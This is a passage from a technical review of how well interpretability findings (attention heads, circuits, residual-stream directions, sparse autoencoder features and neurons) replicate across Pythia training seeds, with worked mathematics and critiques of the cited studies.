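In the original run, it rose by 0.83, mostly because the score for "Tom" fell. Accuracy went from 31 to 50 percent. The edited sentence gives no reason to choose Anna over Tom, and a model with no preference would get 50 percent, so the increase doesn't mean the model had begun to solve the task. Editing a nearby unimportant word had a much smaller effect.

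The edit also changes which name is in that position, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of repetition. It doesn't show which heads are involved either, because any mechanism that responds to the second "Tom" would give a similar result.

The edit has the advantage of working on any run without a search for matching heads. In the nine other 160M runs, each at its own floor, it raised the logit difference every time. The average increase was 1.08, which brought the average logit difference to +0.05, almost exactly neutral.

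The nine runs include three ordinary seed runs and all six decoupled runs. The averages for each group are:

| Group | Floor accuracy | Rise in logit difference | Range of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seed runs (1, 3 and 5) | 23.6% | 0.94 | 0.58 to 1.18 |
| New data seed only | 28.8% | 1.21 | 1.03 to 1.35 |
| Labeled as new weight seed only | 30.7% | 1.08 | 0.86 to 1.51 |

With three runs in each group, these differences mean very little. The groups differ in both accuracy and the effect of the edit by less than one would expect from the variation within them.

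The last group, the weight-seed runs, is also mislabeled, because these runs are imperfect repeats of the original run. Two of them responded to the edit almost exactly as the original did, with rises of 0.86. The third had a rise of 1.51, the largest of all nine, so an accidental repeat differed from the original more than any run with a new seed did. Some of this difference may come from the choice of checkpoint, since each run's floor has to be one of the few checkpoints saved in this period.

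Only seeds 1, 3 and 5 count as independent replications, since the other six runs share the original's starting weights. The effect appeared in all three, so we can say with 95 percent confidence that it occurs in at least 37 percent of such runs. The true rate is probably much higher, and the other six ordinary seed runs at 160M are available to check this.

Dahiya and Blondin tested individual heads in a 160M model they trained themselves, not in these nine runs. The evidence for copying was weaker in the 160M model. Replacing 12 harmful heads raised the logit difference by 0.18, with a 95 percent interval that only just excluded zero. In a comparison with 200 sets of similar heads, the chosen set scored 0.319 and the best other set scored 0.316.

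Only two of the 12 head labels also appear among the original run's 21. Labels don't correspond between runs, so chance alone would produce an average overlap of about 1.75.

The study also examined two of Stanford's GPT-2 runs. In both, disrupting an early response to repetition helped at step 1,500 but did harm by the end of training, and the head that later became the suppressing head had almost no effect at step 1,500. The suppressing heads are both in the eleventh of twelve layers, which is mild evidence that their position replicates. The study emphasizes that they are different heads (10 and 7), but head numbers within a layer are arbitrary.

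The only result for 70M is from the original run. Its logit difference at the floor was −2.33, lower than in any of the four larger models tested the same way. Replacing the first feed-forward block's output with its output for a sentence without the repetition raised the logit difference by 1.81. The token edit would be a quick way to test whether the nine 70M seed runs behave similarly.

### What 1,000-step gaps hide

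All three studies depend on events between steps 500 and 3,000, but Pythia's only public checkpoints in that range after step 512 are at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. A head that formed at step 1,050 in one run and step 1,950 in another would first appear at the step 2,000 checkpoint in both, although the second run needed almost twice as much training.

The suppressing head in the original 160M run was almost inactive at one checkpoint and fully active at the next, so nobody can tell from the public files whether it developed over 50 steps or 900, or what else changed first.

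Dahiya and Blondin (2026) trained their own 160M model to see this period in detail and released it in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*. They trained it for 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000, then every 200 steps. Its floor was at step 2,850, but on the public checkpoint schedule it would have appeared at step 2,000 or 3,000.

The extra checkpoints also make the order of events clearer. In this run, the copying heads were measurably harmful by step 1,800, while a set of suppressing heads did not become reliably helpful until step 6,000. That gap is much too large to be an accident of the checkpoint schedule.

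One dense run can't show how much the timing varies from seed to seed. Its floor came at step 2,850 and the original run's at step 2,000. The difference could come from the seed, the corpus or something else in early training, because the dense run used the deduplicated Pile and its loss at step 1,000 differed by 0.29 from that of the released deduplicated model. The two had similar losses from step 2,000 onwards.

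Other researchers have also had to retrain models to study the period when induction heads form. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained a new 14M model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. The paper notes that this run differs from the original in data order and hardware. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) divides training into 100-step intervals and places the formation of induction heads around steps 1,400 to 1,500, which would fall between two of Pythia's public checkpoints.

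Ten 70M training runs with checkpoints saved every 50 steps would show whether 1-back heads form within a few steps of one another or only within the same gap between existing checkpoints. Going by EleutherAI's figures, training one model to step 3,000 should take about 11 A100-hours, so all ten would take about 110 hours and cost only roughly $300 at the price used in the Pythia paper.

### Does timing really replicate better than position?

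The table shows what each study compared across its repeated Pythia runs.

| | Trott | *Start Making Sense(s)* | Dahiya and Blondin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nine at each of four sizes | Nine at 14M | Nine variants at 160M |
| Timing | Attention rises near step 1,000 in all | Attention changes most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all | Accuracy falls below chance early in training in all |
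| Position | Varies, and depends on the measure | Layer 3 in about half, layer 4 in the rest | Not compared |
| Tests that change the input | None at most sizes; ten different stories at 14M | Word order | Token edit |
| Tests that alter a head | None | None | None in the nine; some in one further run |

Timing seems to replicate better than position, even allowing for the coarse checkpoints. The amount of training doubles about 17 times between step 1 and step 143,000, and in all nine 14M runs, attention to the deciding word changed most during the same doubling. Its position was consistent only to within two of the six layers.

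A plausible reason for the regular timing is that all of the Pythia seed runs use the same batch size and context length. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with six combinations of these two settings, using three seeds for each. Induction heads appeared at very similar steps in all three runs of a given combination, and a formula based on the two settings predicted the timing well.

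The particular text a model trains on seems to matter less to how induction heads form. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, induction heads still developed when the researchers masked 95 percent of the training samples in the period when the heads normally form. Examples that strongly influenced the heads were spread evenly through training. These results fit the regular timing of induction heads across the seed runs, which have seen almost none of the same text by step 1,000.

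However, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used all ten runs at each of the five sizes, found that abilities appeared at very different times across runs. One test used a repeated sequence of numbers, in which the model had to predict "9" after seeing "1 … 9 1 … 8". All ten runs at 160M and at 410M eventually succeeded, but at different points in training, and some runs at smaller sizes never did.

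Part of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. Trott averaged attention over thousands of words. Baherwani and colleagues mostly used a single prompt for each ability and recorded the first checkpoint at which the correct token became the model's top prediction. A small difference in probability could delay that checkpoint by many thousands of steps. But they report that tests with several prompts support the same conclusions, so measurement is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

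The definition of success may also overstate how many small models never learn to solve the problem. A run counts as a success only if it gives the right answer at step 143,000, and small Pythia models often get worse late in training. A 70M run that solved the problem at step 50,000 and later lost the ability would count as a failure.

They attribute the differences to the starting weights. The ordinary seed runs also have different batches, so either could be responsible.

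Baherwani and colleagues also ran an experiment on attention heads, the closest anyone has come to testing circuits on the seed runs. They took the first checkpoint at which a model solved the problem and the one before it, then ran the earlier checkpoint with one head's attention pattern replaced by the later checkpoint's. They ranked the heads by how much this helped, then replaced up to 16 patterns at once, which recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. For the number sequence, the important heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that copies.

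This shows that a change in attention patterns alone can produce an ability. But the method picks the best heads separately in each model and doesn't match them between runs. Sixteen heads would also be a third of all the heads in a 70M model, so the result would do little to identify which heads are responsible.

The two sets of findings are consistent if simple components form on a regular schedule but abilities that depend on several components do not. A 1-back head only has to attend to the previous token, whereas repeating a long sequence requires at least two heads to work together over a distance. I expect claims about the timing of a simple head to replicate in most 70M runs, and claims about the timing of a particular ability to fail fairly often.

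### Heads that change places within one run

Position is hard to compare partly because it can change during a single run. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares the induction heads present at first with those present at the end in three models of around 1 billion parameters, and reports that only about a third of the heads in either set were in both. In Pythia-1B, one of the two strongest heads at the start later fell to the minimum score for an induction head.

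*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a similar change in how Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Early in training, a head in layer 15 carries most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and later a head in layer 13 does. The shift in importance between the two 14M heads in *Start Making Sense(s)* may be a smaller example of the same change.

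If a job moves between heads during training, two finished runs in which different layers do that job may have gone through the same sequence and stopped at different points. Comparing the layers at several checkpoints would help to distinguish this from runs that followed different paths. It would also prevent the common mistake of tracing a head backwards from the finished model, which misses any head that did the job earlier and then stopped.

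### Matching every head in a model

The Pythia studies all searched for particular kinds of heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, instead tried to match every head. They trained 26 versions of GPT-2-style models with 2 to 12 layers. They ran each smaller version 50 times, far more than Pythia offers for its small models, and each 12-layer version five times.

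For each head in one run, they looked for the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another run. They measured similarity by the cosine between the two heads' attention scores, averaged over 100 prompts. A head's stability is the average similarity of its best match in each of the other runs:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n} \max_{j}\; \overline{\cos}\,(A_h,\,A_j^{(n)})$$

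Here $N$ is the number of runs, $A_h$ is the attention pattern of head $h$, and $A_j^{(n)}$ is the pattern of head $j$ in run $n$. The bar means an average over prompts.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the final layers. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched best with heads in the same layer, but many in the middle layers matched best with heads in neighboring layers. This agrees well with the 14M seed runs, where the key head is in layer 3 or 4 of six.

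The scores are hard to interpret on their own because unrelated heads can look similar on short prompts. Consider one head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, the cosine between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1n}{n}}$$

This comes to 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts became longer, but some of that fall would happen even if the heads were equally well matched. A score of 0.70 could mean a fairly good match on long prompts or almost none on very short ones. Comparing layers is safer because every layer gets the same prompts.

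The less stable heads also tended to be more important in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy. Training with a different form of weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more consistent without noticeably worsening predictions. How well heads replicate therefore depends partly on the training recipe, so the figures from these models may not apply to Pythia.

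The method would be easy to use on Pythia because the ten 70M runs have only 480 heads in total. It would show which layers are least consistent across runs, but it would compare only where the heads attend, not what they do with the information.

### Whole circuits

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a full circuit analysis repeated across the Pythia seed runs. This would mean searching each run for all the components that carry out a task, removing or isolating them, and comparing the results. The studies above cover parts of this, but the large circuit studies of Pythia use a single run at each size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, searches for circuits in the standard releases at five sizes, including 70M.

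Its results suggest one reason to be careful at 70M. The 70M model got between 30 and 67 percent of the test questions right, while the four larger models got at least 92.9 percent. Several other measurements of the 70M model also differed from those of the larger models. Comparing the 70M seed runs would need an easier task, such as copying a repeated sequence, and some of the runs might fail even at that.

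A comparison of circuits across seed runs would need a baseline for the search method, since *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that circuits from repeated searches of the same model could overlap by only about 20 percent. If circuits from two seed runs also overlapped by 20 percent after their heads were matched, there would be no reason to attribute the differences to the training seed. Researchers should search each run several times and compare the overlap between runs with the overlap within them.

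## Directions and sparse features compared across runs

Directions in the residual stream are harder to compare across runs than attention heads. Heads are separate parts, so comparing them mostly means matching each head in one run to its counterpart in another. A "past tense" direction found in one 70M run is a list of 512 numbers that are meaningful only in that run's own coordinates.

### Why equally good models can use different directions

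Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, and a token's vector is (2, 1). A later part of the model reads the stream with the weights (3, 1) by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, which gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

Now multiply both the vector and the weights by the same rotation matrix:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The token's vector becomes (1, 2) and the weights become (1.8, 2.6). The result is 1 × 1.8 + 2 × 2.6 = 7, the same as before. The two versions behave identically, but their parts are not interchangeable, because applying the first version's weights to the second version's vector gives 5.

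A whole transformer can also be rotated without changing its output if every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream is rotated to match. According to *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share a single rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a 200-million-parameter model after replacing its normalization with a version that treats all directions alike. A random rotation barely changed the model's loss.

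Each run starts from its own random weights, and rotating a model does not change its loss, so there is no obvious reason for two runs to end up with the same orientation. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.04 in size. A direction copied unchanged from one run to another would therefore usually be almost perpendicular to its counterpart.

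### Procrustes alignment

If two runs differ by a rotation, researchers can estimate it by giving both models the same text. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two runs' activations, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, after subtracting each column's average. Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that makes $XR$ as close as possible to $Y$. The squared distance is

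$$\|XR - Y\|^2 = \|X\|^2 + \|Y\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X^\top Y)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation doesn't change the size of $X$, so the first two terms are fixed and the best $R$ is the one with the largest trace. The singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = USV^\top$ splits the product into two orthogonal matrices, $U$ and $V$, and a diagonal matrix $S$ of non-negative numbers $s_i$. Then

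$$\mathrm{tr}(R^\top U S V^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(ZS) = \sum_i s_i z_{ii}, \qquad Z = V^\top R^\top U$$

$Z$ is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix, which means

$$R = UV^\top$$

For example, suppose four tokens have the vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one model, and the second model stores the same vectors after the rotation used above. Then

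$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 6.4 & 4.8 \\ -1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $U$ is the identity, $S$ contains 8 and 2, and $V^\top$ is the original rotation, so the formula recovers it exactly.

### An autoencoder moved between the 70M runs

McCann applied this method to the nine 70M seed runs, using seed 1 as the reference for the other eight. The method compared each pair at seven sites along the residual stream, from the input of the first layer to the output of the last, for a total of 56 comparisons.

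The test used sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features. The encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions in those amounts. The score is the explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An output that is the right size but unrelated to the input would score about −1.

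McCann gave seed 1's autoencoder the activations of the other runs, first unchanged and then after a rotation fitted on one batch of text.

| Measure, averaged at each site | Without rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation between a feature's activity in the two runs | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Share of features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

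Without the rotation, explained variance was negative at every site from the output of the third layer onwards. With the rotation, the autoencoder worked well at every site, best in the middle layers and worst at the input of the first layer.

A similar failure occurred within a single run. At one layer, an autoencoder moved between seed 1's step-3,000 and step-143,000 checkpoints scored −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one.

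Steering vectors, which are directions a researcher adds to the residual stream to change a model's behavior, did not transfer unchanged either. McCann made three from seed 1, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, by subtracting the average activation on one set of 20 sentences from the average on a contrasting set. Adding these vectors in the other runs disturbed predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in seed 1.

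The paper calls this "inverted" transfer, but its measure for Pythia is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and so can't show that an effect has reversed. A random rotation would make the copied vector nearly perpendicular to the right one, with a slight tilt equally likely to be toward it or away from it, so there would be no reason to expect a reversal anyway.

The obvious next step is to rotate the steering vectors before transferring them. According to the paper's abstract, alignment transfers them, but McCann's blog post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists better steering after rotation as an untested prediction. So far, the evidence that alignment helps on Pythia comes from autoencoders.

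McCann also describes the 70M runs as having "no shared I/O". This is true of the weights, because each run learned its own input and output matrices, whereas the runs of some of the paper's toy models shared them. But the 70M runs have the same tokenizer, so token 500 is the same piece of text in all of them, and they all learned to predict text from the same corpus. The result therefore does not show that a rotation would relate models with different tokenizers or training text.

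### How random is the rotation?

McCann also claims that the fitted rotations look like random draws from the Haar distribution, which is uniform over all possible rotations. The blog post invites scrutiny of this claim in particular.

Part of the evidence is the distance between $R$ and the identity matrix, which would leave every vector unchanged. For any orthogonal matrix in $d$ dimensions,

$$\|R - I\|^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

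The trace of a random rotation averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1. For 512 dimensions, the expected distance is therefore $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$, and the middle 80 percent of distances for random rotations fall between about 31.96 and 32.04. The distances for the 56 fitted rotations averaged 31.99, with the middle 80 percent between 31.94 and 32.03. The distance between the two checkpoints of seed 1 was only 16.81, so the measure can detect coordinates that are partly the same.

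This is good evidence that coordinate 5 in one run is no more related to coordinate 5 in another than to any other coordinate. But the distance would look the same if two runs used identical axes and numbered them differently. A random reordering of the 512 coordinates leaves one of them in place on average, which gives a distance of 31.97.

The paper also compares the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations. The eigenvalues of a rotation lie on the unit circle, and for a random rotation in many dimensions they are spread almost evenly around it. The fitted rotations matched this pattern closely. However, a matrix that simply shifts every coordinate along by one place and moves the last to the front would match it too, so the match doesn't show that the fitted rotations lack structure.

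The p-values in this comparison, all about 1.000, are weaker evidence than they seem. The test assumes independent values, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel one another, so they are more evenly spaced than independent values would be. The test statistic would typically be about 0.04 for 512 independent values, and the observed statistics were between 0.007 and 0.010. Testing each rotation separately, as the paper does, doesn't solve this problem, because the eigenvalues within each matrix depend on one another.

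McCann did check for reordering, by measuring the distance from $R$ to the nearest permutation matrix. It was 29.6, which the paper attributes entirely to the search picking the best match. That may not be quite right. In a random rotation of this size, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.135, so even the best permutation should be no closer than

$$\sqrt{1024 - 2 \times 512 \times 0.135} \approx 29.8$$

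If the search also allowed sign flips, that would explain most or all of the difference. If not, perhaps five to ten of the 512 coordinates have close counterparts in the other run.

A more basic problem is that a random-looking $R$ says nothing about whether two models have anything in common. Take any two sets of activations, however unrelated, and rotate the second by a random matrix $Q$. The decomposition becomes

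$$X^\top YQ = US(V^\top Q)$$

so the fitted rotation changes from $R$ to $RQ$, which is uniformly random whatever $R$ was. The evidence that the runs share features therefore has to come from the reconstruction scores.

### What the reconstruction scores leave open

Several checks would help to show what the high scores mean. The paper answers only some of them.

| Question | Answer for the 70M runs |
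|---|---|
| Does the rotation work on text that did not help to fit it? | No result |
| How many numbers does the fit choose? | No discussion (130,816 per rotation) |
| How well do untrained models or shuffled tokens score? | No result |
| Does noise with the right covariance score well? | Yes in a toy model; no 70M result |
| Do the same features become active? | Partly |
| Does one rotation work at every layer? | No result; each site has its own rotation |
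| Do layer normalization and Adam favor certain axes? | No test |

Overfitting is probably not the main problem. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free parameters, but the paper describes a text sample of 65,536 tokens, each of which supplies 512 numbers. If the activations were pure noise with equal variance in every direction, fitting a rotation to that many tokens would produce a correlation of only about 0.08. The batch size matters, because with 4,096 tokens the correlation would be about 0.3. Scoring the fitted rotation on fresh text would settle the question and take very little compute.

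The bigger issue is that explained variance measures only how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input, which here is the other run's rotated activation. It doesn't measure how close that activation is to seed 1's activation for the same token. A high score therefore shows that the autoencoder can reconstruct the rotated activations, but not that the two runs represent each token in the same way.

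The toy model has about 104,000 parameters and tracks matching brackets. McCann gave its autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the noise scored between 0.94 and 0.98 even though it contained no features. Real activations from another run scored only slightly higher after rotation, between 0.976 and 0.990. A rotation that lined up the directions with the most variation could therefore produce most of the recovery without matching any individual features.

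Shuffling the tokens of one run before fitting the rotation would test whether the recovery reflects shared features. Shuffling destroys the correspondence between tokens but keeps the covariance, so the fit could still align the few largest directions. If explained variance stayed high, the recovery would be little evidence of shared features.

Some of the variance may come from a single token position. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the residual vector at the first position in Pythia-70M is nine times as long as the median. Its squared length is therefore about 81 times as large. In a sequence of 256 tokens, that one position would contribute

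$$\frac{81}{81 + 255} \approx 24\%$$

of the total squared length, if the others were all of median length. A rotation that handled the first position well would gain a lot of explained variance from it. Researchers should report scores with and without that position.

An untrained control is also important because some structure exists before training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) found that about a third of the long-lasting features present at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M were already weakly active at step 0. Pythia's step-0 checkpoints make this control easy.

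The correlations between features' activity are a better test of whether the runs share features, since they compare the same feature on the same tokens. They rise from almost nothing to between 0.25 and 0.44, where a perfect match would give 1. This is a real improvement, but many features remain poorly matched at most sites, so "the same features up to a rotation" is too strong a description.

The method can't show that a rotation is the best description either, because its formula only produces orthogonal matrices. A fair comparison would also fit an unrestricted linear map and score both on new text. If the rotation scored about as well as the unrestricted map, that would support the rotation account.

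Fitting a separate rotation at each site gives the fit more freedom than the theory allows. The exact symmetry applies one rotation to the whole residual stream, so a rotation fitted at layer 2 should also work at layer 5. If it doesn't, the runs differ by more than a change of coordinates.

### A puzzle in the decoder directions

McCann also compared, without any rotation, the decoder directions of autoencoders trained separately on each run. At the intermediate layers, the average cosine between a feature and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93, and at least 99 percent of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5. The paper warns that decoders can match even when the encoders fail.

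A random rotation would be very unlikely to produce cosines this high, because the best match among 4,096 randomly rotated features would have a cosine of about 0.16. The observed cosines are also higher than the average of 0.79 that *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports for autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same 70M model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed had just 30 percent of their features in common.

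The decoders of McCann's autoencoders probably match because the autoencoders all started from the same random weights and didn't move far from them. Their text sample had 65,536 tokens, while the autoencoders in the neighbor-crowding study trained on at least 500 million. If so, the match isn't evidence of shared features. The same explanation might account for why an unrotated autoencoder reached 0.75 at one of the earliest sites, since a large set of nearly random directions can reconstruct almost any input moderately well. McCann has released the code, so other researchers can check how the autoencoders were initialized.

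None of this rules out the rotation account, and raw directions probably don't transfer between runs. But the decoder cosines don't show that the runs share features. Repeating the experiment with well-trained autoencoders and different tool seeds would make the other results more convincing.

### Layer normalization and Adam

The symmetry between rotated models is not exact in Pythia, for two reasons. The less important one is layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, rescales the vector to a standard length, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The next matrix can absorb the learned factors, and rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Only the subtraction depends on a particular direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal, so the model can still be rotated freely in the other 511 dimensions.

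When Elhage and colleagues replaced layer normalization with a version that has no preferred direction, certain coordinates still took extreme values. They concluded that layer normalization was not the cause and suspected the optimizer, Adam.

Adam scales the update to each weight separately. On the first step, it divides each component of the gradient by its absolute value, so a gradient of (3, 4) gives an update proportional to (1, 1), which points in a different direction from the gradient. If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the update is proportional to (1, 0), which points along the gradient. Two models that start out identical up to such a rotation therefore stop being equivalent after the first step.

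*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent treats rotated models alike, while Adam is unaffected only by reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. Singh tested this with pairs of transformers that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The pairs stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56 percent. The experiment rotated coordinates inside the heads, but the same argument applies to the residual stream.

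Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested the residual stream directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter language model on short stories, and the residual stream's preference for particular axes disappeared when they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent.

Pythia's runs used Adam, so their coordinates could be slightly less arbitrary than randomly rotated ones. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on one pair of runs at each of the five sizes with repeated runs. They ran 627 sentences through both models in each pair and matched each coordinate in one model to the most correlated coordinate in the other. They then scored the matches on held-out sentences and repeated the procedure after a random rotation.

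If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them would make no difference. At the end of training, the average correlation was between 0.009 and 0.017 higher with the original axes than with rotated ones. This advantage was close to zero before training and grew mostly after step 30,000. It increased at every model size, including 70M, which is hard to attribute to chance, but one pair of runs per size is not enough to measure how much the advantage varies between seeds.

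The effect is small, however. In a wider comparison of Pythia-160M with 12 other models, including a second 160M run, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. A rotation chosen to align the models produced a much better match than either, even on sentences not used to choose it. This supports the more modest version of McCann's conclusion, that the coordinates are close to arbitrary and that aligning them reveals similarities a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would miss.

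### Neurons that match without a rotation

Feed-forward neurons differ from residual-stream coordinates because each neuron's value passes through a nonlinear function separately. Rotating the neurons would change what the model computes, but reordering them would not. If two runs use the same neurons, researchers should therefore be able to match them without an alignment step.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such matches in Stanford's five GPT-2 runs at each of two sizes, and in Pythia-160M. They measured each neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and found the most correlated neuron in each of the other runs. They then subtracted the best correlation with randomly rotated neurons:

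$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other runs, $\rho$ is a correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is a correlation with a rotated neuron. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, but acknowledged that there was no principled threshold.

| Model | Share of neurons that are universal |
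|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.26% |

(For GPT-2 medium, the paper also gives a count of 1,253 out of 98,304 neurons, which is 1.27 percent.)

The universal neurons often had clear roles. Some responded to a single word or letter, others to a comma just before the current token, and others to a subject such as medicine. Their best matches in the other runs tended to be at a similar depth. The large majority of neurons had no close counterpart, so a claim about a single neuron in one run will usually not hold in another unless the researcher has checked that the neuron recurs.

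Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the subtracted baseline could produce the same pattern. A neuron whose best match has a correlation of 0.9 counts as universal when the baseline is 0.3 but not when it is 0.45. A baseline that rises with model size would therefore lower the share even if the real matches were just as good.

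Neither explanation accounts for Pythia-160M's low share of universal neurons, which is less than a third of GPT-2 small's even though both models have 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Something else about the training recipe or the architecture must matter, so the GPT-2 figures are a poor guide to Pythia. No one seems to have published this share for the 70M seed runs.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 runs, reports that these neurons appear early in training and that over 80 percent of them remain universal at later checkpoints. It also reports that removing them significantly worsens the model's predictions.

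*Features have life history. And we should care* repeated its analysis on three more 160M seeds and two more 410M seeds. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12 percent, and most of them had appeared by step 1,000 in every case. This supports the claim that the number of persistent features and the time when they form are similar across runs. Because the individual features weren't matched between runs, it doesn't show that any particular feature exists in all of them.

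### Testing a direction in the seed runs

To check whether a direction from seed 1 has a counterpart in seed 3, a researcher can start by using one set of text to fit a single rotation $R$ that maps seed 3's whole residual stream onto seed 1's. The researcher can then measure, token by token on another set of text, how much of seed 1's activation the rotation predicts. Under this mapping, a direction $v$ from seed 1 becomes $vR^\top$ in seed 3.

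The test is whether adding $vR^\top$ to seed 3 changes its behavior in the intended way, for example by making positive words more likely. The measure must be signed to distinguish the intended effect from a reversed one or from general damage. Useful comparisons are the unrotated direction, random directions of the same length, and a direction found from scratch in seed 3. If the rotated direction works about as well as the one found from scratch, the finding has transferred. If only the one found from scratch works, both runs have such a direction, but the rotation didn't map one onto the other.

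All of this would take little compute, since McCann ran the Pythia and toy experiments in about nine hours on a consumer graphics card. The 160M runs with new data seeds share the original run's starting weights, so they could also test whether those weights set the orientation of the residual stream. If they do, the rotations between these runs should be much closer to the identity than the distance of $\sqrt{2 \times 768} \approx 39.2$ expected by chance, and directions might transfer between the runs with little or no alignment.

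## Randomness that comes from the interpretability method

Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on the seed 1 model has a feature for past-tense verbs, but an autoencoder trained on the seed 3 model doesn't. The two models may represent the past tense differently. But an autoencoder also starts from random weights, so a second autoencoder trained on the seed 1 model might have lacked the feature too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to rerun the method on the same model and see how often the finding recurs.

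The tool seed is the number that fixes the method's own random choices. For an autoencoder, these are the starting weights and sometimes the order of the training text. For a circuit search, the random choice is usually the sample of prompts.

### Matching the features of two autoencoders

Two autoencoders list their features in arbitrary orders, so researchers first have to pair them up. The simplest score for a feature is its cosine with the most similar feature in the other autoencoder:

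$$s_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the first autoencoder and $d'_j$ is that of feature $j$ in the second. Most studies say that a feature recurs if its score is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. That sounds lenient, but random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never come so close. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, no feature reached 0.7 after a random rotation of one of the two autoencoders.

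Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They give every feature exactly one partner, choosing the pairing that gives the highest average cosine similarity. They do this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder directions, which determine what a feature responds to. A feature counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

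### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features.

Seven more autoencoders brought the total to nine. On average, about 35 percent of the features in one autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in each new autoencoder, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8$). Features must therefore differ widely in how reliably they recur.

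Frequently active features tended to recur more than rare ones. Many unmatched features still had good explanations, so a feature that makes sense to a human may not appear in another autoencoder.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated each feature's chance of recurring. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights, and calculated

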